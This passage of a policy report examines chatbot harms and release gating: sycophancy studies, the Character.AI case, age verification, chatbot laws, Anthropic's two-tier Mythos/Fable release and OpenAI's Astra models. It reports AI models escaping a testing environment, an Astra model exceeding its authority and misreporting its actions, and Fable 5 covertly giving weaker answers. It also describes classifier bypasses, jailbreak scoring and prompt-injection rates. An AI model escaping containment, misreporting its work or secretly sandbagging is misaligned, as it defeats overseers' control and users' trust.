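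This conflicts with Ibrahim and colleagues' finding that training on cold answers did little or no damage. Two differences between the experiments may explain the conflict. Ibrahim and colleagues ran this test on larger models, which seem to lose abilities less easily during further training. They also rewrote the answers to be direct and concise, while Shi and colleagues left theirs unchanged.

Shi and colleagues then trained the models on 4,803 examples that more closely resembled the tests. With these examples, warm answers lowered scores by at most three percentage points on each of TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and MedQA, but they still lowered all three models' scores on a test of honesty under pressure by between 9 and 23 points. The reply therefore weakens the claim that warmth makes models lose factual knowledge, but does little to reduce the worry about dishonesty.

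A more selective approach worked better for honesty. The researchers trained the models to be direct about mathematics, firm with users who were wrong, professional about medicine and warm when someone needed emotional support. Honesty rose by 20 points in one model and fell by 6 to 8 points in the other two, a smaller drop than with uniform warmth. Llama's rate of sycophantic answers also fell, but only from 96% to about 90%.

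Other researchers have looked for sycophancy inside the model. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) reports that adjusting a model's internal activity can change how often it gives in to a user's false claim without affecting its praise or its agreement with true claims. That would make the harm separable. But *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) found that an adjustment meant to reduce sycophancy also cut a model's agreement with some correct statements by 30% when users wrote neutrally. Before the adjustment, the model was sycophantic only 5% of the time under neutral wording, compared with 93% when users wrote casually. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) found no workable adjustment of this kind in either model it tested.

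On this evidence, warmth and flattery are probably separable in principle, though developers cannot yet separate them reliably. OpenAI's report that it made GPT-5 warmer without increasing flattery also suggests they are separable, but it relies on the company's own tests, which had failed to detect the problem in April.

### Character.AI and the Garcia case

Harms are harder to separate from benefits when a company sells companionship. On Character.AI, people create chatbots with invented personalities and talk with them, sometimes for hours a day. Without the emotional pull, the product would lose much of what its customers come for.

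Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot modelled on a character from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. In May 2025, federal judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. She held that the app was a product where Garcia's claims concerned defects in the app, but not where they concerned ideas or expressions within it. She also declined to rule at that stage that a chatbot's output was speech protected by the US Constitution.

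This distinction is clear for a missing age check, which is part of the app whatever the chatbot writes, but much less clear for sycophancy. A lawyer could call constant agreement a design choice, since the company trains the model to behave that way, or expression, since it consists entirely of words. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so neither a jury nor an appeal court resolved the point. Conway's ruling is an important early decision, but it does not bind other courts.

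Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18. It first limited their chat time to two hours a day, then removed the feature by 25 November. Teenagers could still use other features, such as making videos and stories. This went further than filtering certain topics, because the company treated open-ended chat itself as unsuitable for minors.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In a court document quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), it blamed high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". It owed more than $50 million, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. The filing is therefore weak evidence about whether a companion service can survive without minors, since expensive technology and lawsuits over earlier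 conduct could have bankrupted the company anyway.

Character.AI warned in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it would close the platform if it found no suitable buyer. In early December it announced a winning bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. The company says the service will continue and the accounts and data of under-18s will not pass to the buyer.

### How companies determine a user's age

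The simplest age gate asks for a date of birth. It costs almost nothing and collects little information, but a child can type a false year.

Another method estimates age from behaviour. OpenAI introduced such a system for ChatGPT in most markets in January 2026. Its predictions are based on how long an account has existed, when and how the person uses it, and the age they have stated. If the prediction is under 18 or uncertain, ChatGPT applies its protections for teenagers, which limit material such as graphic violence, sexual role-play and depictions of self-harm. Adults who are wrongly restricted can restore full access by proving their age through Persona, an identity-checking company, for instance with a selfie.

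Software can also estimate age from a face. In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published tests of six such programs. On a set of visa photographs, the average error had fallen to 3.1 years, from 4.3 years in 2014. Error rates were almost always higher for women's faces than for men's. With an average error of about three years, a program can distinguish most 12-year-olds from most 30-year-olds, but it can't reliably distinguish a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old. A company can guard against mistaking minors for adults by asking anyone who looks younger than, say, 25 for a document that proves their age. This mostly inconveniences young adults.

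Identity checks are more accurate if the document is genuine and belongs to the person presenting it. But a teenager may use a parent's verified account, and some adults have no suitable document.

Any method of estimation has to trade one kind of mistake against another. Suppose a service has a million users, of whom 100,000 are minors, and its system misses 10% of the minors and misjudges 5% of the adults. It will restrict 90,000 minors and 45,000 adults, and leave 10,000 minors with full access. One restricted user in three would be an adult. Making the system more cautious would catch more of the missing 10,000 but restrict more adults as well. (These rates are invented.)

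How much an adult loses when mistaken for a minor depends on what the gate controls. In ChatGPT they lose some content but can still use the model, while on Character.AI they lose the main feature until they prove their age. An adult unwilling to submit a document or a picture of their face may have to use the teenage version indefinitely.

That reluctance is reasonable. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed that a breach at a contractor may have exposed images of identity documents that about 70,000 users had submitted in disputes about their age. A chatbot company may also hold a record of someone's most private thoughts, and an identity check can attach a legal name to it. In Character.AI's bankruptcy, 42 attorneys general objected to a sale of its users' chats. Estimating age from behaviour avoids collecting a document from everyone, but it requires the company to analyse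 how each person uses the service.

### Laws on chatbots and minors

California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users, and to tell users that the chatbot is artificial if they might reasonably mistake it for a human. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them to take a break at least every three hours, and take steps to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or encouraging sexual conduct. People injured by a violation can sue. However, the law does not require operators to verify age, and because the extra duties towards minors depend on what the operator knows, an operator that learns less about its users may have fewer duties towards them.

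The GUARD Act, a bill before the US Congress, would go much further by banning minors from using AI companions and requiring age checks for everyone who uses a chatbot, K-12 Dive reported. Companies would have to check age with a government document or a comparable method, rather than accept a stated age, and repeat the check periodically, according to Barchart. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 30 April 2026, which sent it to the full Senate. Civil liberties groups objected that its wording was too broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*.

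Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reported in August that another Senate committee had advanced four child-safety bills, some of which covered chatbots. The House had already passed a competing package, which several senators called "toothless".

In Australia, industry codes registered by the online safety regulator have applied to AI companion chatbots since March 2026. They require services to check users' ages before giving access to pornography and certain other harmful material, and breaches can carry penalties of up to A$49.5 million. Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s, which began in December 2025, is a separate law and does not apply to chatbots as such.

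Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 US states in 2026. Many of these laws and bills depend on a definition of a companion chatbot, which is hard to apply to general-purpose models. Character.AI clearly fits, but ChatGPT is harder to classify. Adam Raine's parents say he started using it for homework. A narrow definition would miss that kind of use, while a broad one could require identity checks for a spreadsheet assistant. Technology companies have an obvious interest in a narrow definition, and McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that they have pushed for rules that exempt some of their main products.

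### Adults whom an age gate leaves exposed

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of distress among ChatGPT users. In a given week, about 0.15% of active users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users, so these shares amount to roughly 1.2 million and 560,000 people. A further 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI cautioned that such conversations are rare and hard to detect. The figures also do not show that ChatGPT caused the distress, since many people turn to it because they are already unwell.

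The estimates don't separate users by age, but an example shows how many users in crisis even a perfect age gate could miss. Suppose that 10% of users are minors, that 1% of adults are in crisis, and that minors are three times as likely as adults to be in crisis. Among 1,000 users, nine adults and three minors would be in crisis. A gate that identified every minor would protect three of those 12 people, and one that missed one minor in ten would protect 2.7 on average.

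The lawsuits describe adults made vulnerable by medical conditions that an age check would not detect. A man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide (Law360, *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*). Another case concerns a person with epilepsy who died after ChatGPT allegedly drew up a schedule for reducing her seizure medication (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

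The controls on isotretinoin target the drug's danger far better than age gating does for chatbots. A pregnancy test detects the condition that makes the drug harmful, whereas age is only a rough sign that someone may be vulnerable to a chatbot.

A company could instead look for distress in the conversation, whatever the user's age. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that an updated GPT-5 gave the response OpenAI wanted in 91% of a set of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. Improvements like this also reach adults, whom an age gate doesn't protect, but the updated model still failed in nearly one in ten of those conversations. A model can also be too cautious to answer a user's question. When Shi and colleagues added emotional remarks to medical questions, an unmodified Llama model's accuracy fell from 43% to 29%, and it sometimes referred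 the user to crisis services without answering.

### Why minors may be owed more

An age gate that protects only minors can still be worthwhile, even if most vulnerable users are adults. Societies forbid the sale of alcohol to children but allow it for adults, many of whom it kills, because children are worse at judging the risk and adults have a stronger claim to make their own choices. Similarly, an adult who knowingly chooses a flattering companion has given a kind of consent that a 14-year-old has not, and the 14-year-old may have had little experience of human friendship to compare it with.

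The strength of this reply depends on what the age gate blocks. Teenagers lose very little if it blocks sexual role-play, but they could lose more if it blocks all conversation, because some use chatbots to ask questions they are too embarrassed to ask anyone they know. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, argues that age verification and blanket bans have proved ineffective on social media, and prefers parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms. Parental controls do little for a child whose parents are absent or part of the problem, so they are a weak substitute for age gating where a company knows its product is dangerous to minors.

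Age gating can also make a product riskier for adults if the developer loosens limits for them. When OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement, it described age prediction as support for a version of ChatGPT designed for over-18s, based on "treating adults like adults". Looser limits on fiction or sexual content may be reasonable for adults, but looser limits on sycophancy would be much harder to defend, because a person with a delusion is poorly placed to notice that a chatbot is reinforcing it, whatever their age.

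## Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, one model released in two tiers

Age only roughly predicts whom a chatbot will harm. When the danger is deliberate misuse, a company can sort users by more relevant criteria, such as their identity and the work they do. In April 2026, Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of the model's skill at hacking. In June it took this approach instead, releasing a successor of similar ability in two versions, Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for vetted users. This case is the closest there is to a direct test of the argument for refusing general release.

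### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview

Without human help, Mythos Preview could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and write working attacks that exploited them. Because these skills are dual use, Anthropic announced on 7 April that only selected partners would get the model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives examples of flaws the model found. One in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let anyone who could connect to a machine crash it. Another was in the video software FFmpeg. Automated tools, which Kapoor and Narayanan call superhuman at finding flaws, had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching the problem.

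Anthropic withheld the model at its own discretion, as its written rules did not require it to. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company assesses catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, and Anthropic judged those risks to be low. Anthropic states in a footnote to the system card that the decision did not come from the policy. The company could therefore reverse the decision later without breaking its own rules.

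Outside tests supported the claim that the model was unusually capable. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also built a simulated company network in which an attacker needs 32 steps to take full control, about 20 hours' work for a person. Mythos Preview took full control in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

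The simulated network was an easy target because it had no defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, but the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. It also expected better results with more computing power, because the model was still making progress when it reached the testers' limit.

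### Project Glasswing

Anthropic called the restricted release Project Glasswing. It began with eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software. It expected other models to have the same skills soon, and wanted defenders to fix as much as possible first.

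On 2 June Anthropic admitted 150 more organisations to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and health care (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations*, 2026). The new organisations came from more than fifteen countries, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Tolomia's *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (2026) reports that partners had by then found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

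The number of flaws found is a poor measure of safety, because someone still has to repair them. CyberScoop cited a joint report in which three security organisations expected attackers with AI to find and exploit flaws faster than defenders could patch them. Even a patch can help an attacker, because it reveals where the flaw was. In one of Anthropic's tests, a Mythos model took 31 minutes to write an attack on a Windows flaw that was already public, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

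### The same model, released twice

In early June, CyberScoop was still reporting that Anthropic would not release models of this class to the public, because it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic released one on 9 June, nine weeks after first declining to do so. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) credits increased work on safeguards, for which the company moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of people working on them in the month before launch.

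Fable 5's classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation attempts. A flagged request goes to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user sees a notice. Glasswing partners received Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable 5 but without the cybersecurity blocks.

Anthropic reported that when nobody tried to evade the classifiers, they stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on its hacking tests. Outside testers in a bounty programme spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and found none, but the AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic accepted that it probably could not prevent every universal jailbreak. It aimed to make them so slow and costly that it could catch an attacker before they did much harm.

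Anthropic began keeping all traffic to Claude Mythos and Claude Fable for 30 days, including traffic from business customers, so users gave up some privacy to use them. The company later developed a system that lets businesses keep the records on their own infrastructure.

### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

Anthropic deliberately sets the classifier's threshold to block a band of probably harmless requests as well as dangerous ones, and calls this band the "safety margin". If the classifier slightly misjudges a dangerous request, it will probably still block the request. A jailbreak that gets only slightly past the threshold also won't reach anything dangerous.

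Many of Fable 5's false positives were therefore deliberate. Anthropic made the margin much wider than for any earlier model so that it could release the model's other abilities sooner. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had just joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

Anthropic blocked almost everything in biology. Its earlier classifiers had covered only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. The company no longer thought this was enough, because models had become better at practical laboratory science and well-funded groups might want to use them.

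Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that a precise filter was hard to build because beneficial research can involve dangerous material. Scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the germ it protects against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom. Waiting for a better classifier would have delayed the whole release by weeks or months, so Anthropic released the model with a broad filter. Both a person asking what a blood test meant and a professional virologist got the weaker model. Across all users and subjects, fewer than 5% of sessions involved a fallback to it.

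### The order of 12 June

Three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on both models. The order required Anthropic to immediately cut off foreign nationals, inside or outside the US. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including the defenders who were using Mythos 5.

The government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, one of the Glasswing partners. The researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) says officials feared that hostile groups could get past the safeguards. It also cites a Politico report that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily.

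Anthropic then tried the same tasks on weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws. Every model tested could write the demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest. On this evidence, the bypass had reached only the safety margin, and its marginal risk was close to zero. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government, and the government then lifted the controls.

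The government had some reason to act quickly, because nobody could be sure at first how much further the technique would go, and officials could lift the controls later. But nationality was a bad way to decide who kept access. If Anthropic had been able to apply the order exactly, an American criminal could still have used Fable 5, while a security engineer at a British hospital would have lost access.

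Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. On 26 June the government approved its return to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Officials seem to have been more comfortable letting known users have a dangerous model than letting everybody have a restricted one.

Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. The change made the model less useful in order to block something that small, older models could still do. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, building on the approach in a 2 June executive order.

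### A proposed scale for jailbreaks

The company and the government had no agreed way to judge how serious the bypass was. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its proposal scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, including weaker models
- **Breadth:** how many different kinds of attack it helps with
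- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort someone needs to turn it into a real attack
- **Discoverability:** how easily someone can find or learn the technique

Capability gain measures marginal risk, and Amazon's bypass would score low on it. A universal jailbreak would score high on breadth. Discoverability can change suddenly, because a technique known to only a few specialists becomes available to everyone once somebody posts it online.

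The proposal does not set the score at which a company or government should take a model offline, which was the issue in June. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to start work on a fix as soon as it confirms the severity. Its example is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks, so a fix would come too late for the first victims. Companies would also be scoring their own products' failures unless somebody else did it.

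### How the restrictions narrowed

Since July, Anthropic has let the public model handle more requests in both restricted fields.

| Date in 2026 | Change to the public model | Work it still passed to a weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Launch of Fable 5 | Most biology and chemistry, and a wide range of cybersecurity |
| 1 July | Stricter cybersecurity classifier | The same, plus more routine coding and debugging |
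| 7 August | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | Virology, toxicology, molecular design and other research biology |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1, with 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity | Writing attacks, testing defences by attacking them, and searching compiled programs for flaws |

For the August change, Anthropic consulted experts to rewrite the classifier's list of permitted and forbidden content, then retrained the classifier. About 85% of the biology requests that had previously triggered a fallback no longer would. This mainly helped people asking about symptoms, test results or schoolwork. Professional biologists benefited little, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for their research.

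The 60% figure for cybersecurity reflects a change of policy as well as a more accurate classifier. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that users could now ask the model to find software flaws, but not to write attacks on them. Requests to find flaws had counted as too risky in June. They were also most of what the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to carry out before the government's order.

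The new line is easier to justify than the old one because someone repairing software needs to know where the flaw is but often does not need a working attack, while an intruder needs both. Some defenders do need the attack, and their requests can look the same as an intruder's.

### Vetting professionals

For such requests, Anthropic vets the user. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the three levels of access the company introduced in October. Individuals can apply only for the lowest, Defense Access. Red Team Access and Specialized Access are for organisations. Glasswing members moved to Specialized Access, and Anthropic and the US government jointly review every new applicant for that level.

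Applicants have to prove who they are, describe their work and meet security requirements. Anthropic also considers whether a government could force an organisation to hand over its access, and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Approval covers work on an organisation's own systems, so a security firm needs separate permission to use the model for its clients. Anthropic monitors use and can withdraw access. Unlike an identity check at sign-up, this oversight continues after access is granted, somewhat like the repeated checks on patients taking isotretinoin.

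Biologists waited longer for access than security workers did. In late August, eleven weeks after the launch, Anthropic still limited most researchers in biology and chemistry to its Opus models, and had only just enrolled the first participants in a programme it developed with the US government. By November, life scientists could apply for the newest version, Mythos 5.2, through the Life Sciences Verification Program. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same division, with Fable for all users and Mythos for vetted ones.

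A company can also share a model's results without giving people the model. Since 21 August, business customers have been able to have Mythos 5 scan their code through a product called Claude Security. They receive a list of flaws and proposed fixes, but cannot instruct Mythos to write an attack. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much less risky than direct access. The product could also reach organisations that have no security experts to vet. A list of flaws is still sensitive, so the arrangement depends on customers scanning only code they own.

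### What average scores leave out

On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work done on a computer, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened, but the gap is well within the test's margin of error, since Anthropic reported a standard error of about four points for version 5.1. The safeguards made more difference on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test, where Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%.

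These averages depend heavily on how many of a test's tasks the classifiers block. In a hypothetical example, they block 2% of the tasks, and Mythos would solve 75% of those while the fallback model solves 40%. The overall score then falls by only 0.7 points (2% of 35), as it did on the science test. But someone whose whole job consists of such tasks would see their success rate drop from 75% to 40%. The session rate at launch is also an average, so a virologist could have been switched to a fallback model in nearly every session while the overall rate stayed below 5%.

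Anthropic reports version 5.2's results in the most restricted fields only for Mythos, which scored 76.3% on a cybersecurity test and 85.1% on a protein design test. A biologist deciding whether to pay for Fable would find Fable's scores on these tests more useful. Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% on protein design without safeguards, so a vetted scientist could get nearly the same help from a cheaper class of model. Unvetted scientists do not get the version without safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, most applications send flagged biology requests to the older Opus 5.

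### Hidden limits on AI research

Fable 5 launched with one restriction that users could not see. If asked for help with building leading AI models, such as designing the systems that train them, it would give a deliberately weaker answer without telling the user, rather than refuse the request or pass it on. Anthropic described this in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the passage, in which Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic and fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

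Anthropic's terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, and the company did not want to help the people most willing to break that rule. Keeping the limit secret would have made it harder to evade, because people who see a block know which requests to reword. But a researcher who received a poor answer could not have known whether the model was incapable or restricted, and might have dropped a good idea as a result.

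The policy drew fierce criticism, and Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "anti-science". The day after the launch, Anthropic apologised and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff". Fortune (2026) reported that the company would now visibly route flagged requests to Opus 4.8 and give developers using the API a reason. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether.

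Besides the secrecy, Jeremy Howard objected that Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own AI research while hindering everyone else's, so AI would continue to advance and the company's lead would grow. He proposed that the leading laboratory instead let others use its model for AI research and stop doing so itself. AI Futures Notes also raises concerns about what companies do with powerful models internally, which restrictions on customers do not limit.

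### Who chooses the users

By June, organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). A security firm that has the model can find flaws that its competitors miss, so admitting one firm and not another can affect who wins business. At that point Anthropic had no date for a formal application process. The October programme is fairer because it has published criteria and anyone can apply, but Anthropic, which sells the model, still decides most applications.

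Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually be the best place for large security projects like Glasswing. Such a body could also vet users, much as a neutral board could have chosen who examined GPT-2. It would have less reason than a company to favour large customers, but it would need details of the model's abilities that companies prefer to keep secret.

The US government has also gained influence over these choices. The new Glasswing members in June came from more than fifteen countries, but only US organisations could use Mythos 5.1 when Anthropic launched it in September. The company said it was working with the government to widen access. Hospitals in other countries face the same attackers as American ones, but the people they serve cannot vote for the US officials who help decide whether those hospitals get the model.

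Anthropic's own scientists did not have to wait. The company reported in June that Mythos 5 had made parts of its drug design work about ten times faster. *Claude accelerates protein design* presents later results from Anthropic's Mythos and Opus models, obtained while Fable was blocking such work for outside researchers. This gave Anthropic a head start in a field where its classifiers were holding others back, though it can reply that it already knows its own staff, which is the purpose of vetting. Behnam Neyshabur, who formerly co-led the company's effort to build an AI scientist, argued that concentrating these abilities slows scientific progress.

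### Doubts about the danger

Some critics suspect that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that the hidden research limits strengthened the argument that AI safety has been "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Anthropic had also filed confidentially to go public just over a week before it launched Fable 5, and a reputation for building models too powerful to release could attract investors.

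The AI Security Institute's results are the best evidence against this suspicion, because they come from a government body with nothing to sell. They show a real advance, though a smaller one than the word "dangerous" might suggest, since Opus 4.6 could already complete half the steps of the simulated attack. In the June comparison, weaker models reproduced one demonstration and a few flaws. That is far easier than taking over a network, so the comparison does not show that the danger was invented.

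Other critics thought the danger was real and the safeguards too weak. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Fable 5 Is a "Mythos-Class" LLM Available to All, Anthropic Announces* reported warnings from security experts that the guardrails might not be sufficient. In September, after further testing by its own staff and outside organisations, Anthropic said it had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak in Fable's cybersecurity safeguards. Fable 5.1 now allows users to find flaws, however, and tests for ways around the safeguards would not reveal an attacker who used it to find a flaw and then wrote the attack with another model.

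## GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

Anthropic uses two tiers to isolate a harm by choosing who gets the full model. OpenAI, also worried about hacking, relied on the same idea for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra in 2026. In September it cancelled a third model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of the model's own behavior, which choosing the users could not have fixed.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Main worry | Decision |
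|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | June and July | Misuse of its cybersecurity and biology abilities | Preview for customers cleared by the US government, then general release |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Much stronger hacking ability | Release in phases, with the strongest cyber abilities kept for trusted testers |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September | The model exceeded its authority and misreported its actions | No release |
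| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | Hacking, and the ability to speed up AI research | Public release with stricter cyber safeguards |

### Government clearance for GPT-5.6

In an executive order on 2 June 2026, President Trump called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the US government access to the most capable AI models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. But at the government's request, OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 as a preview to customers the government had cleared, then released it generally.

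OpenAI objected to the process, while the White House denied that the company had needed permission. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the process as a licensing system in practice. That seems fair, because the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Mythos and Claude Fable in the same month, which gave companies good reason to treat a government request as more than advice.

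An informal licence can be worse for everyone than a formal one. A licensing law would normally set a standard, give officials a deadline and let the applicant appeal. A company cannot easily appeal a refusal when the government says no permission was needed. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release details of the framework, so outsiders could not check whether officials would treat two equally dangerous models alike. In the *Pfizer* case, EU politicians could decide how much risk was acceptable, but they had to obtain a scientific assessment first and explain their reasons.

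There is still a case for involving the government. A company that earns money from each customer is a poor judge of how much risk outsiders should bear, and officials may know things about hostile groups that a company does not. Both reasons support a public process with published criteria, which the GPT-5.6 preview lacked.

Clearing customers also did nothing to prevent the break-in at Hugging Face that became public that summer, because the models involved got out of OpenAI's own testing environment. According to Fortune (2026), they were GPT-5.6 Sol and an OpenAI model that the company had not released.

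### The Critical rating

GPT-6 Astra was much better at hacking. It was the first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's written policy on the safeguards that dangerous abilities require. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that Astra, given suitable tools, can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and develop new attacks on them without anyone directing it along the way.

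When the UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview in April, it could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. OpenAI's description of Astra goes further, but it is a company's rating of its own model. The rating also describes what a skilled user could do with Astra without safeguards. It determines how strong the safeguards must be, and OpenAI can still sell a Critical model if it judges them strong enough.

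OpenAI began to act before it was sure of the rating. On 7 August it said it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. This was precaution in roughly the sense of the *Pfizer* judgment, because OpenAI took temporary measures while it gathered more evidence about a serious danger that its test results pointed to but did not prove.

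The break-in at Hugging Face had already led OpenAI to pause some of its most advanced training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks. OpenAI used the time to isolate its systems better and expand its monitoring. It held back some larger training runs for later versions of Astra for longer, and restarted one of them on 28 August. These pauses slowed development as well as release, which is what AI Futures Notes had asked of companies that delay a model.

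### Safeguards and a short head start

OpenAI's policy requires safeguards for a Critical model even when only its own staff use it. For Astra, the company introduced:

- encryption and tighter access controls for saved copies of the model
- tests of the model's conduct that it had to pass before staff could use it
- an initial period of restricted use inside the company
- monitoring of all work in which the model used tools, with alerts to people who could stop it

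OpenAI paused any internal work that did not meet these conditions until the work complied. It then built a similar monitoring system for customers, which covers all their use of Astra with tools and requires significant computing power. Anthropic's classifiers for Claude Fable mainly check for dangerous requests. OpenAI also uses classifiers, but this monitoring system checks for actions the user never requested, such as the model bypassing a security control to finish an ordinary task.

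OpenAI released Astra to the public in phases. Organisations in a programme called Daybreak Access got it on 3 September, and paying ChatGPT customers and developers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) explains that businesses got access first so that they could repair vulnerabilities.

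A few days is very little time for repairs. If defenders fixed 10% of the remaining flaws each month, as in the earlier example about open models, a five-day head start would let them fix less than 2%. GPT-2's stages lasted nine months, and Anthropic's partners had nine weeks with Mythos Preview before the public got a model of that class. Astra's lasting protection came from limiting its most powerful cyber abilities to a small group of trusted testers, who could continue to find and repair flaws after everyone else had the restricted version.

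OpenAI withheld some of Astra's abilities from the public. On 30 September, Google went further and restricted a whole model, Gemini 4 Argon, to vetted security experts. This approach relies less on a classifier recognising every dangerous request, because a criminal who fails the vetting cannot send any. But it also keeps the model from people who would only have used it to write a report or plan a budget. How much they lose depends on how much better Argon is than the models they can already use.

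### What improved in GPT-6 Astra

Astra behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol on most of OpenAI's measures. In a simulation using more than 54,000 tasks from OpenAI staff's use of Codex, the company's programming agent, Astra's actions drew about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misconduct as Sol's. Astra also did better than Sol in all six categories of a test of safe behaviour towards teenagers, with the largest gains on eating disorders and on age-restricted goods and dangerous activities.

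The model also became better at resisting prompt injections, in which an attacker hides an instruction in something the model will read, such as a web page, hoping the model will obey it instead of the user. In OpenAI's automated tests, the share of these attacks that failed rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, which means the share that succeeded fell from about one in 27 to about one in 476.

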